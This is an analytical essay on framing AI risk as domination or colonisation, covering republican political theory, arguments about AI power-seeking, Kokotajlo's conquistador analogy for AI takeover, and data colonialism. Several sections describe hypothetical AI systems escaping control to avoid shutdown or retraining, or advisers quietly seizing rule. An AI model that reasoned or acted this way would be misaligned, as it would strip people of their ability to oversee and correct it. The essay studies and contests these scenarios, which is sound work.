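# "Dominance" and "colonisation" as descriptions of AI risk: the critics' case and the evidence on concentrated power

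## Who is said to dominate whom

The risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) became a public issue in 2023, after the company OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4, programs that hold conversations and write text. In May, the heads of several AI companies and leading scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio, who signed it, notes in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that Yann LeCun, who has also won computing's Turing Award, publicly disagreed.

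People on every side of this argument use words from the history of conquest, above all "dominate" and "colonise", but mean different things by them. Some mean AI systems subjugating humans. Others mean the companies that build AI having power over users, workers and poorer countries. Still others mean a ruler or small group using AI to subjugate everyone else.

The same speaker can present companies as the threat in one speech and AI itself in another. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the president of Brazil, told an AI summit in India in February 2026 that a handful of conglomerates were appropriating the data of citizens, firms and public bodies. When few control the algorithms and the digital infrastructure, he said, "we are not talking about innovation, but about domination", according to Tech Policy Press' *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*. In June, according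 to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula diz que IA é um monstro que vai fugir do controle* (2026), he called AI a monster that would escape human control. Competition law or publicly owned data centres might address the complaint about conglomerates, but they would do little to keep AI under human control.

### What the words mean

Domination has a fairly exact meaning in political philosophy, thanks mainly to Philip Pettit. He works in a republican tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, and its standard example is the slave of a kindly master. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, the master has a protected right to whip his slaves whenever he likes, but he means well and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, these slaves would have a good deal of it, and a slave who learned to stay on the master's good side would become freer over time.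 Republicans find both conclusions absurd, because the slaves do as they wish only with their master's permission.

Domination is being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other ever uses it. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts as interference removing one of a person's options, replacing it (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. His modern example is an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about the government but indulgently allows such speech at election time. The employee has latitude but not liberty, because the employer could still punish the speech. The republican remedy is to reduce the master's power or the slave's dependence on it, since a kinder master would still have the power to interfere.

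Pettit also requires the dominating party to be an agent, individual or collective, that is aware of its power, though the dominated person need not know about the relationship. A company can meet that condition, but it is less clear that software can. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms, together with the companies behind them, already dominate people, because they shape what users do and think and give executives influence over elections, while users and even governments have few ways to hold anyone to account. Hamilton also discusses the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who hold that algorithms have no wills and so cannot be dominating agents, although an algorithm may transmit the will of its creators. If Pettit is right about awareness, the charge against today's platforms is strongest when it names the company as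 the dominating agent and the algorithm as the means it uses.

The answer may differ for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the kindly-master example to it. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that computers, once in control, might keep us as pets if we were lucky, and Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Citizens can live freely under a government because they can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. They could not contest the decisions of a machine able to outwit every attempt at restraint, or overthrow it, so it would dominate them even if it always treated them well.

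Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that by the same reasoning we should hope God does not exist, since a good God would also have unchecked power over us. The comparison challenges the idea that domination is always bad, but it does not refute Sparrow's diagnosis, and Luck grants that friendliness alone would not prevent domination.

Alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue its intended aims, does not settle whose aims those are. An aligned system could answer to the public, a company's board or a dictator, and under a dictator its reliability would be the problem. Alignment also would not end domination by the machine itself unless people could still overrule it in practice. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that they could. Independent central banks are tolerable partly because legislators can, and occasionally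 do, change their mandate. A formal power to overrule an AI system is worth little if its overseers lack the practical capacity to use it, and where the domination comes from the gap in ability itself, reforming the institution does not remove the cause.

The dictator's case is an example of power concentration, in which a small group gains largely unchecked power over everyone else, in this debate by controlling capable AI. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar writes that surveillance, persuasion and control technologies could help small groups or authoritarian leaders entrench their rule. Power is already unequally distributed. Hadshar points out that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.

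Colonialism is a narrower term than domination. It means that one people rules another and extracts from it, with a doctrine that justifies doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism* traces the word to the Latin *colonus*, a farmer, because colonists usually settled the land they took while keeping their allegiance to the country they came from. Republican theorists pair the lightly governed colony with the kindly master, because a parliament that can take a colonist's penny can also take the last one. The doctrine deserves as much attention as the extraction. John Stuart Mill, a lifelong employee of the East India Company, defended despotic government abroad as a way of improving the governed, but could not explain what would keep such a government good when it was not accountable to the people it ruled.

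Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias speak of "data colonialism" roughly because companies that gather data from poorer countries arguably extract something and arguably have a doctrine of progress to justify it, though they send no settlers. An AI system that took land and factories for its own ends might displace people much as settlers did, but it would not need a civilising mission to do so.

### Why a machine might seek power

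AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity for their own ends. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes it from humans using AI to seize power. Fear of takeover is part of the wider debate on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A takeover need not kill anyone; on Bales's definitions, humanity could lose its say over how civilisation develops while individuals kept the ability to build decent lives. Bales also warns that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting AI that powerful is speculative.

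Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lays out the argument in six steps, with 2070 as the horizon:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would, but that look good enough to deploy.
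4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with damage on the order of a trillion dollars.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance of the whole sequence at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later.

Much of the philosophical dispute concerns the fourth step, the claim that a machine would seek power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out the usual argument for it. An agent will do better at almost any goal if it continues to exist, if nobody alters its goal, and if it has more resources. A robot told to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so if it has been switched off. Philosophers call these convergent instrumental goals, meaning that they are useful for a very wide range of ends. The operators of a misaligned system can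 switch it off or retrain it, so it has a reason to escape their control even if it has no malice or desire to rule.

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2021. Their model agent moves among states and assigns a value to each. It cannot leave the shutdown state, but if it stays on it can reach several others. An agent that values shutdown at 3, and nothing else above 2, will switch itself off. If the value of shutdown is swapped with that of a state the agent can reach by staying on, it stays on. Across all such rearrangements of the values, at least as many favour staying on as favour shutdown, because staying on gives the agent access to more states that could have the high value. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that agents of this kind would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

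Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the theorem but denies that it predicts much. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep. By the theorem's way of counting states, most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, so the danger would be easy to remove. If a sophisticated agent would instead avoid Dreamland, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. Thorstad also argues that agents do not acquire their values at random. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could, in a sense, have preferred any number of crimes against her, but the number of those alternatives does not mean that the person helped her by chance.

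Thorstad's argument rests on a distinction between finding power useful, pursuing it, and pursuing it to the point of catastrophe. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, out of concern for other people's welfare and the rule of law. A takeover requires an agent willing to permanently disempower humanity for the sake of its goals, and Thorstad sees little reason to think that training will produce one. In support, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give every living human tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible reasons.

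The GPT-4o exchange about tumours is weak evidence because it tests only whether the system knows what people want. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the standard reply that a system may know what people wanted and still not do it. The distinction itself is harder to dismiss. Tarsney defends part of the argument from the general usefulness of power. Often nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals, and then the argument predicts little. It predicts more when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, so it probably gains force as systems become more capable and people hand them more control. It does not settle what values training gives them, which is an empirical question.

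*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the theoretical case for such power-seeking relatively strong but the empirical evidence weak, with no convincing real-world example of an AI system doing it. AI systems have become much more capable since then. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This progress weakens objections to the takeover argument that rest on what AI cannot do, but it does not answer objections about what AI would try to do, such as Thorstad's.

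### Five questions and three standards

Anyone who says that AI dominates or colonises somebody owes an answer to five questions:

1. Who holds the power?
2. Over whom?
3. By what means?
4. What checks it?
5. Which remedy follows, if the description is right?

The usages come apart quickly under these questions.

| | AI systems over humans | Companies over users, workers and countries | A ruler or small group over citizens |
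|---|---|---|---|
| **Means** | Superior planning; control of economic and military systems | Data, targeted content, ownership of infrastructure | Surveillance, persuasion, AI in place of human supporters |
| **Checks** | People's ability to overrule or shut down the systems | Courts and regulators, where they can keep up with multinational firms | Elections, courts, the ruler's need for human cooperation |
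| **Remedy** | Alignment, or not building such systems | Accountability in law; alternatives to the dominant firms | Limits on who may control capable AI, and for what |

The remedies can conflict. Placing all advanced AI under one tightly guarded authority might make a takeover less likely, but it would also give that authority the kind of power that Hadshar worries about. Breaking up a dominant company might protect its customers but leave more developers racing one another. A well-designed policy may therefore do harm if it is based on a mistake about who holds the power.

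A description can succeed in different ways, including as a literal claim or as an analogy, and its defenders sometimes shift from one to another under criticism. "The platform dominates its users" may be literally true. In Pettit's sense, it is true if the company can interfere at will in its users' choices, which one can check against the company's contracts, its software and the law. Minsky's remark about pets is an analogy, so the test is whether the feature that matters in the familiar case, a pet's dependence on its owner's goodwill, would also be present in the new one.

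Other descriptions are meant to mobilise people. The signatories of the 2023 declaration presumably hoped to move governments to act when they listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such language works if it leads to laws, money and attention, and a false description may do that better than an accurate one.

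## The Spanish and Portuguese conquests as a model for AI takeover

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a few hundred Spaniards, and two years later the capital of the Aztec Empire fell to an army he helped lead. Francisco Pizarro brought down the Inca Empire in the 1530s after arriving with an even smaller force. People who worry about AI takeover use these events to answer the common doubt that a new AI system could win when it would start with very few resources and the rest of the world would have nearly all of them.

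Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, worked the comparison out for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He added a third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He also warned at the outset that he was not a historian, that he had not looked into the cases in detail, and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI. His figures are roughly these:

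| | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Force** | About 500 men, 13 horses, a few cannons | 168 soldiers | Usually about 1,000 Europeans |
| **Opponents** | An empire of several million people, with a capital of over 200,000 | A much bigger empire | Richer and more populous states, some with more cannons |
| **Time taken** | 1519 to 1521, for the capital | 1532 to 1572, for full dominance | 1506 to 1513, from plan to completion |
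| **Conditions** | Resentful Aztec subjects; smallpox partway through | Civil war and an epidemic | Local conflicts, but no plague or civil war |

Cortés and Pizarro both began by capturing the ruler. Cortés asked for an audience with the Aztec emperor in Tenochtitlan, the capital, then took him hostage in his own palace and governed through him. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and enlisted the survivors. The city's people rose up in the summer of 1520 and drove out the Spaniards, who suffered heavy losses. The Spaniards returned the next year with a much larger army of local allies. Pizarro told the Inca emperor that he came in peace, ambushed him at their meeting, and for months gave orders through him.

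Kokotajlo credits technology with part of this success. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but local weapons could still kill an armoured man, and gunpowder was scarce. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than he did. His "non-expert guess" is that the conquerors were also more cunning in strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience. The Portuguese had been capturing ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century, and Pizarro had Cortés's example to copy. Their opponents had no such experience and were divided, so the newcomers could always find a faction to side with.

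He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, little knowledge of its opponents, and quarrels in its own ranks. Its technology and cunning need only be somewhat better than its opponents'. He infers that takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes think. Better software for piloting drones, breaking into computers, analysing intelligence and persuading people might be enough, and such an AI would not need godlike powers such as swarms of self-replicating machines.

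One objection is that Kokotajlo picked three famous winners. He replies that all three came from the same small region within a few decades, which would be an odd coincidence if they were merely lucky or gifted. He had not heard of Albuquerque on the morning he started writing, but guessed from the first two cases that a third must exist and went looking. That counts in his favour, though a search for another successful conqueror would not turn up those who failed.

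### How much smallpox explains

The first serious criticism, from several readers including Matthew Barnett, was that Kokotajlo had understated the role of disease. He qualified his conclusion, saying it held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but later withdrew the qualification. He wrote that after reading three long history books, he had decided his original claims were correct.

Smallpox reached Mexico with the expedition that the governor of Cuba sent to replace Cortés. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, a medical review, says the disease took five months to spread from the coast to Tenochtitlan, where it killed the ruler Cuitláhuac. Within six months, the review says, it had killed between a fifth and a third of a population of about 25 million. PBS, the American public broadcaster, puts the loss in the capital at 40 per cent in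 a single year and says Cortés could not have won without smallpox. By contrast, McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, reports that another historian, Francis Brooks, argued that the 1520 epidemic was mild and had little lasting effect.

Smallpox cannot explain Cortés's early successes, because he had won his first allies, entered the capital and captured the emperor before the epidemic began. Much of the dying also came long after the conquest. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) attributes a further 7 to 17 million deaths to epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576, and suggests that the cause was a fever native to Mexico. The case for disease is therefore strongest for the final siege. PBS overstates the case even there, because it puts Cortés's force at perhaps a thousand including his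 allies, while Kokotajlo's figures put the allies alone at 80,000 or more. A paper for Noticonquista (2021), a history project of Mexico's national university, treats the epidemic as one cause among several, which seems about right.

Even if smallpox killed 40 per cent of the people in Tenochtitlan, the survivors far outnumbered the Spaniards, and the disease killed Cortés's allies too. But an epidemic that kills a ruler and his commanders in the middle of a war can weaken a state more than the number of deaths suggests. In Peru, where smallpox arrived before the Spaniards, Pizarro found an empire already in a civil war. Albuquerque is Kokotajlo's best evidence that a conqueror can succeed without an epidemic. Albuquerque, however, wanted ports and never tried to rule the empires behind them. His career shows that a moderately better-equipped force can take strongholds from much larger powers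 and keep them, but it doesn't show that such a force could take over the world.

The later reading does not settle the matter as firmly as the withdrawn qualification implies. One of the books was William Prescott's history of Mexico and Peru, published in the 1840s. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of eight recent books, criticises the tradition that Prescott founded for making brave and resourceful Europeans the main actors and giving everyone else supporting parts. Prescott's account is therefore about as favourable as any to the view that the Spaniards succeeded through their own skill. Even so, after reading it, Kokotajlo put Cortés's chance of winning without the disease at only above 10 per cent and possibly above 50. On that estimate Cortés might have won anyway, but he could also have needed a lot of luck.

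### Who besieged Tenochtitlan

The objection about allies is more damaging, because for some weeks in 1521 the outcome of the siege depended on warriors whom Cortés could not order to stay. The historian Matthew Restall writes in Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* that Spaniards made up less than 1 per cent of the besiegers. Kokotajlo's own numbers are similar, at about 1,000 Spaniards beside 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors. Most of these warriors were Nahuas, as were the Aztecs, and many had been Aztec subjects until recently. At the end of June the defenders killed over a dozen Spaniards in one battle and captured 68 more, about a tenth of the company. Tens of thousands of the besiegers then went home. They returned in July, when the defenders were in retreat, and the city fell in August.

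Historians now tend to reject the question that makes the story so striking, which is how a few Spaniards defeated a huge empire. Dyck considers it misleading because a few Spaniards did not do it. Stefan Rinke's book, one of those in the review, describes the fall of the city as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of Mexico. Groups such as the Tlaxcalans, long-time enemies of the Aztecs, joined the Spaniards because they found them useful. Restall now regrets using the term "native allies", since it was often local leaders who recruited the Spaniards.

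Kokotajlo can answer that he never left out the local allies, since he calls them crucial to Albuquerque's success and says that the conquests succeeded largely through diplomacy. The Spaniards also broke their treaties and ended up ruling the people who had fought beside them. The essay is weakest in explaining how the smallest partner in the coalition ended up in control. Kokotajlo asks why no ambitious local ruler exploited the Spaniards' quarrels as they exploited everybody else's. He answers that cunning was part of the reason, but that it was "mostly other things", which he does not identify.

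Technology is one possible explanation for the Spanish victories. The historian Camilla Townsend argues in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that the Spaniards' technical lead, which included ships, navigation and printing as well as steel and horses, was large enough to ensure their victory. She finds little evidence for the old story, which Kokotajlo also rejects, that people in Mexico seriously took the Spaniards for gods. In her account, the Mexicans saw the gap in technology at once and responded to it intelligently. Other historians give the gap less weight. R. Alan Covey, whose work Dyck also reviews, gives examples of Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

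This disagreement matters for AI because Kokotajlo's argument depends on the conqueror being small and its advantage being moderate. The advantage was large if Townsend is right, and the conqueror was a coalition of about a hundred thousand people if Restall is right. The cases still support the more modest claim that a small, better-equipped newcomer can enter a conflict among much larger powers, help one side win, and end up ruling both.

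That may be the more useful claim for AI takeover. Kokotajlo sketches a takeover in which people with AI advisers fight people without them, rather than humans fighting robots. By the end, the advisers are the real rulers and use the humans who obey them to put down the rest. The early stages would be hard to tell apart from power concentration, because everyone, probably including the faction itself, would see one human faction using AI to beat another. Precautions aimed only at an AI that acts alone would not address this kind of takeover.

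### How complete the conquest was

Kokotajlo's word "quickly" also needs qualifying. Restall argues that when the last Aztec emperor surrendered in August 1521, the thousand or so Spaniards present were very far from controlling Mexico, and that two city-states on the winning side, Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala, were poised to become the region's leading powers. Campaigns in and around the former empire continued for another 26 years, with Spaniards still a minority in their own armies. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikels, a Maya people who had allied with the Spaniards, rebelled against them twice. In Peru, by Kokotajlo's own dates, forty years passed between Pizarro's arrival and complete Spanish dominance.

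In 1521 the Spaniards dominated, in the republican sense, little more than the ruined capital. The conquests of Mexico and Peru took decades, which is evidence against the idea of a single decisive moment after which resistance is pointless. A slow AI takeover would also give people decades to organise, but that is limited comfort, because the people of Mexico and Peru spent those decades fighting and still came under Spanish rule.

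### More precedents, and the problem of motive

In January 2026 James D. Miller published *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a catalogue of historical parallels for thirteen risks from superintelligence, written with extensive help from an AI system. It includes Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese, along with the British settlement of Australia, the Norman conquest of England and the East India Company. Kokotajlo uses the conquests to argue that even a moderate advantage can be enough, whereas Miller argues that a superintelligence would have a far larger advantage than Cortés did, so its victory would be less surprising than his. Miller also credits the fall of the Aztecs to "a tiny coalition", a picture that Restall has spent years correcting.

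Two of Miller's other parallels avoid some of the problems with the Cortés comparison. One is the partition of Africa in the late nineteenth century, when European states divided the continent by negotiating with one another and drew borders with little regard for the people who lived there. The parallel suggests that rival AI systems could shut humans out without merging or being on good terms, as long as they preferred to bargain among themselves. But the powers that partitioned Africa were industrial states with armies and treasuries, so their success does not show that a newcomer with few resources could do the same.

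The other parallel is with invasive species, such as rabbits in Australia and brown tree snakes in Guam. A few animals arrive, breed fast, and drive slower native species towards extinction. This comparison assumes that AI systems copy themselves freely and compete with humans for the same resources. It does not assume that they want to conquer, since the animals have no such aim.

The Manchu conquest of China may be Miller's closest match for the AI adviser scenario. In 1644, after rebels captured Beijing, a Ming general let Manchu forces through the Great Wall to help him defeat the rebels. The Manchus helped him, then put their own emperor on the throne. A government that handed its army and administration to an AI system in an emergency might likewise be unable to take them back.

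The physicist Stephen Hawking said on television in 2010 that a visit from aliens would probably go much as Columbus's landing in America had, which "didn't turn out very well for the Native Americans" (quoted in Khan, 2010, *Scientists weigh in on Stephen Hawking's alien warning*). He repeated the comparison in 2016 (National Geographic, 2018). In a separate warning about AI, he told the BBC in 2014 that an AI might redesign itself at an ever increasing rate and bring about the end of humanity. The magazine Skeptic (2014) set his remarks about aliens and AI side by side.

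Hawking expected the worst of aliens because, he said, we need only look at ourselves to see what intelligent life can become. The philosopher Julian Savulescu replied that aliens might be thoroughly different from us. The same objection applies to using the conquistadors as a model for AI. Cortés wanted to conquer the Aztec Empire before he had seen it, and we can't learn from his campaign whether a machine would want anything similar.

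The conquests bear on the fifth of Carlsmith's six steps, whether an AI already seeking power could take nearly all of it, but not on the fourth, whether it would seek power in the first place. Cortés's disobedience does come close to the problem of alignment, though. He was supposed to be working for the governor, but his expedition was illegal, and when the governor sent soldiers to bring him back, he won them over.

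### Possible and probable

Kokotajlo mainly set out to show that a small actor can come to rule a much larger society without first being stronger than everyone else combined. A single good example is enough to show that this is possible, and the conquests of Mexico and Peru are hard to explain away, even after the corrections about smallpox and allies.

Estimating how often such attempts succeed requires counting the failures. Kokotajlo says that the conquistadors had few, but he counts by empires and passes over some that the historians in Dyck's review describe. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado, a veteran of Cortés's campaign, led an expedition from Guatemala to seize the northern part of the Inca Empire. He lost many people in the snow of the Andes, found that a rival Spaniard had got there first, and went home. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela for less than thirty years.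 Neither case appears in catalogues of precedents for superintelligence, since Miller looks for cases in which a feared pattern did cause harm.

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, an essay on forecasting, argues that stories are good for conveying a risk but bad for predicting one, because most are too specific to be probable and their chains of cause and effect are too short and simple. The usual alternative is to check how often similar events turned out badly. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried this for AI more capable than humans, believing that nobody had done so before, but acknowledged that such AI is in a real sense unprecedented.

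The difficulty is deciding which class of historical cases superintelligence belongs to. It could count as a technically stronger society meeting a weaker one, which has often gone very badly for the weaker society. It could equally count as a new technology, and humanity has so far survived all of those. Cortés's conquest is an example only of the first class, so citing it assumes that superintelligence belongs there without arguing for it.

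### Who counts as colonised

Critics also object to the politics of the analogy. Casting AI as Cortés and humanity as the Aztecs puts everyone among the colonised, including citizens of the colonising countries, and obscures the difference between them and the descendants of people whom Europeans actually conquered. For many of those descendants, conquest continues. Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan* opens with Hugo Sánchez, a street vendor in Mexico City, who said in 2006, "I don't think they're done conquering us yet."

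The familiar version of the conquest also makes Native people seem invisible or powerless, and ICT, a Native American news outlet, praised Restall's work for challenging it. Miller's catalogue repeats that version when it warns that human interests could become as politically irrelevant as those of indigenous communities under colonial empires, though Tlaxcala was politically important in 1521.

A defender of the analogy can reply that warning about a future harm to everyone does not diminish the harm that some people have already suffered. The comparison frightens people only because they accept that the conquest was a catastrophe for the conquered, and Kokotajlo says that by calling the conquistadors successful he means that they achieved their goals, not that the result was good. If AI systems took control of the whole world, the descendants of colonised peoples would lose as much as anyone.

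I think this reply is right about the logic, but it answers the complaint about emphasis less well, because a story with only two sides leaves out the differences among the people on the losing side. The people of Mexico in 1521 included besiegers and besieged, lords who expected to gain from the war, and enslaved porters who had no say in it. A takeover that worked through human allies would divide people in the same way, and those who already had the least power would probably be the last to be offered an alliance.

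## Data colonialism and the dispute over the word

The best-known theory that treats technology companies as colonisers is data colonialism, which the communication scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias have been publishing on since 2018. The term means that corporations appropriate human life as data on a large scale. The theory concerns power that companies already have, so it does not depend on any forecast about superintelligence. The complaint that the conquest analogy puts everyone among the colonised also applies to this theory, because it holds that companies can colonise anyone, including Americans.

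### Land, data and consent

Couldry and Mejias (2026), in *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, reduce colonialism to two principles. Colonisers seize vast assets around the world for the benefit of an extractive elite, and they have a way of thinking that justifies the seizure. AI companies treat almost everything that artists, musicians and writers create as fair game for training large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and their data centres use a great deal of land and natural resources. Couldry and Mejias think this is enough for a prima facie case that the industry is colonial. The pope has also used the word "colonialism" to describe it.

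Their earlier work is mostly about the users of digital services. Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, describe the new colonialism as the conversion of people's lives into data for profit. A company records what people say, buy and do, turns the record into property, and sells or uses it on terms those people had little part in setting. Companies justify this by claiming that the data is there for the taking, as colonial powers said of land they declared empty, and that nobody can understand or develop the world without collecting as much data as possible.

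In *Data Grab*, Mejias and Couldry (2024) compare clicking "Accept" on a website's terms and conditions with contracts that colonised people could not understand. Their most striking example is the Requerimiento, a proclamation that Spanish lawyers drew up around 1513 for conquistadors to read aloud to the people whose land they were taking. Listeners could accept Spanish rule and the superiority of the Catholic Church, or face dispossession and enslavement. They understood none of the proclamation because it was in a foreign language.

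The comparison works well for consent, because in both cases the stronger party drafts the terms, the weaker party can't realistically assess them, and the stronger party treats the outcome as permission. It works less well for refusal, because people who rejected the Requerimiento faced war, whereas someone who rejects a website's terms usually only has to do without the website. That can still be a serious loss if an employer, school or government office requires the service, so the comparison is closest for services people cannot avoid.

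In southern Africa in the late nineteenth century, advisers to Lobengula, king of the northern Ndebele, distrusted the telegraph wires that the British South Africa Company was putting up in his country. They thought the white men meant to use the wires to tie up the king. Couldry and Mejías argue in *Colonialismo de datos* (2026) that the advisers were right to be suspicious. The company, led by Cecil Rhodes, went to war with the Ndebele in 1893. The theft of copper wire was one of the pretexts, and the telegraph was decisive in coordinating troops. By 1930 about half the country's land had passed to European immigrants, who made up 5 per cent of the population.

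Rhodes's company used soldiers as well as the telegraph in its conquest. The media scholars Segura and Waisbord object that data collection lacks the brutal physical violence of colonialism, and they prefer the term "data extractivism". Couldry and Mejias accept that violence plays a smaller part in data colonialism, but they answer that colonisers always used other methods too, including law and supposedly scientific record-keeping. They argue that the core of colonialism was a claim by a few people to the whole world's resources.

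The victims also lose different things. The Ndebele lost the land that settlers took, but people whose data a company copies still have the data. They lose control over its use and, if they are artists, perhaps part of the market for their work. In *'Data Colonialism' and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun (2025) gives another reason to doubt that data resembles land or oil. She points out that data has no raw form, because datasets sort people into categories such as gender and race. She thinks the harm is less like stealing a community's land than like rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers. If so, the most colonial thing about data is the power to classify people, and paying them for their data would not remove that power.

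Couldry and Mejias make a weaker and a stronger claim. The weaker one is that companies profit from inequalities that colonialism left behind, as Facebook did when it launched its Free Basics programme in Africa and elsewhere. The stronger one is that companies are seizing data on a par with the seizure of the Americas, and that this will lay the foundations for a new stage of capitalism. They draw on historians such as Sven Beckert, who puts slavery and colonialism at the core of capitalism's history. Beckert's work supports their account of the past, but what they say about data is largely a prediction.

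### What outlasts colonial rule

The weaker version owes much to the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano. Most of Latin America became independent in the early nineteenth century, but Quijano argued that the hierarchies of race, knowledge and labour the colonisers had created survived. He called this persistence coloniality.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac brought the idea to AI research in *Decolonial AI* (2020). Two of the three worked at DeepMind, Google's AI company, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry. They describe five "sites of coloniality", present-day inequalities that they trace to colonial history.

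| Site | Examples from Mohamed and colleagues |
|---|---|
| **Algorithmic decision systems** | Predictive policing in New Delhi; biometric identity systems in India and Kenya |
| **Ghost work** | Poorly paid people who label data for AI, many of them in former colonies |
| **Beta-testing** | The consultancy Cambridge Analytica trying out its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya |
| **National policies and AI governance** | India, Indonesia and South Africa refusing to sign a 2019 declaration on data flows that they felt ignored their interests |
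| **International social development** | "AI for good" projects that treat a social problem as a technical one |

The examples vary in strength. Mohamed and colleagues write that Cambridge Analytica chose to use its tools in Nigeria and Kenya partly because data protection laws there were weak, and that it meant to use them later in American and British elections. That order fits Nigeria's 2015 election better than Kenya's 2017 election, which came after both the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first victory.

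A harm in a former colony is not necessarily a result of colonialism, so the connection has to be traced. Halpern, in a commentary on Azadeh Akbari's "Uneven Datafication", asks for such work on particular colonial histories in place of broad analogies between empires and platforms. This can be hard, as the case of Venezuela shows. Posada (2026), in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, draws on interviews with 38 data workers, most of them Venezuelan, and argues that the industry depends on existing inequalities within and between countries. But Venezuela has been independent for two centuries, and its economic collapse in the 2010s probably does more than colonialism to explain why Venezuelans accept such work. A theorist of coloniality could reply that the collapse also had colonial roots, but would need to show it.

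Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn against reducing people's lives to a contest between "the West and the rest". Their remedies address inherited habits. They want AI researchers to question the assumptions built into their own work, learn from the people their systems affect, and help renew political communities. These proposals might improve what a laboratory builds, but they would not change who controls it.

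### Data work in Kenya

Kenya, a British colony until 1963, offers some of the best evidence on ghost work. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, to have workers in Nairobi label passages about violence, hate and sexual abuse to train software to filter out such material. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour and told the magazine that they had to read 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift. Sama said that the target was 70 passages and that the $12.50 also covered managers and other costs. It said workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, which is less than a third of what OpenAI paid.

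According to the same article, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, so Sama was paying roughly the local rate for low-paid office work. Defenders of outsourcing will say the jobs were therefore no worse than the alternatives, and Mohamed and colleagues grant that such work can bring economic development and flexibility. The colonial argument has to rest on why the local rate is so low, why labour law protects these workers so little, and the work itself, which, unlike a receptionist's, involved reading descriptions of child abuse.

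Sama also supplied most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa, according to *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023). Deciding which posts to remove is a different job from training AI, but the employer and many of the complaints are the same. Thirty former moderators have sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and Sama's Kenyan business for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). One of them accuses the companies of dismissing anyone who disobeyed. These are allegations, and the wider dispute over who is responsible for the moderators' mental health was still going on in November 2026 (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

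### From data to empire

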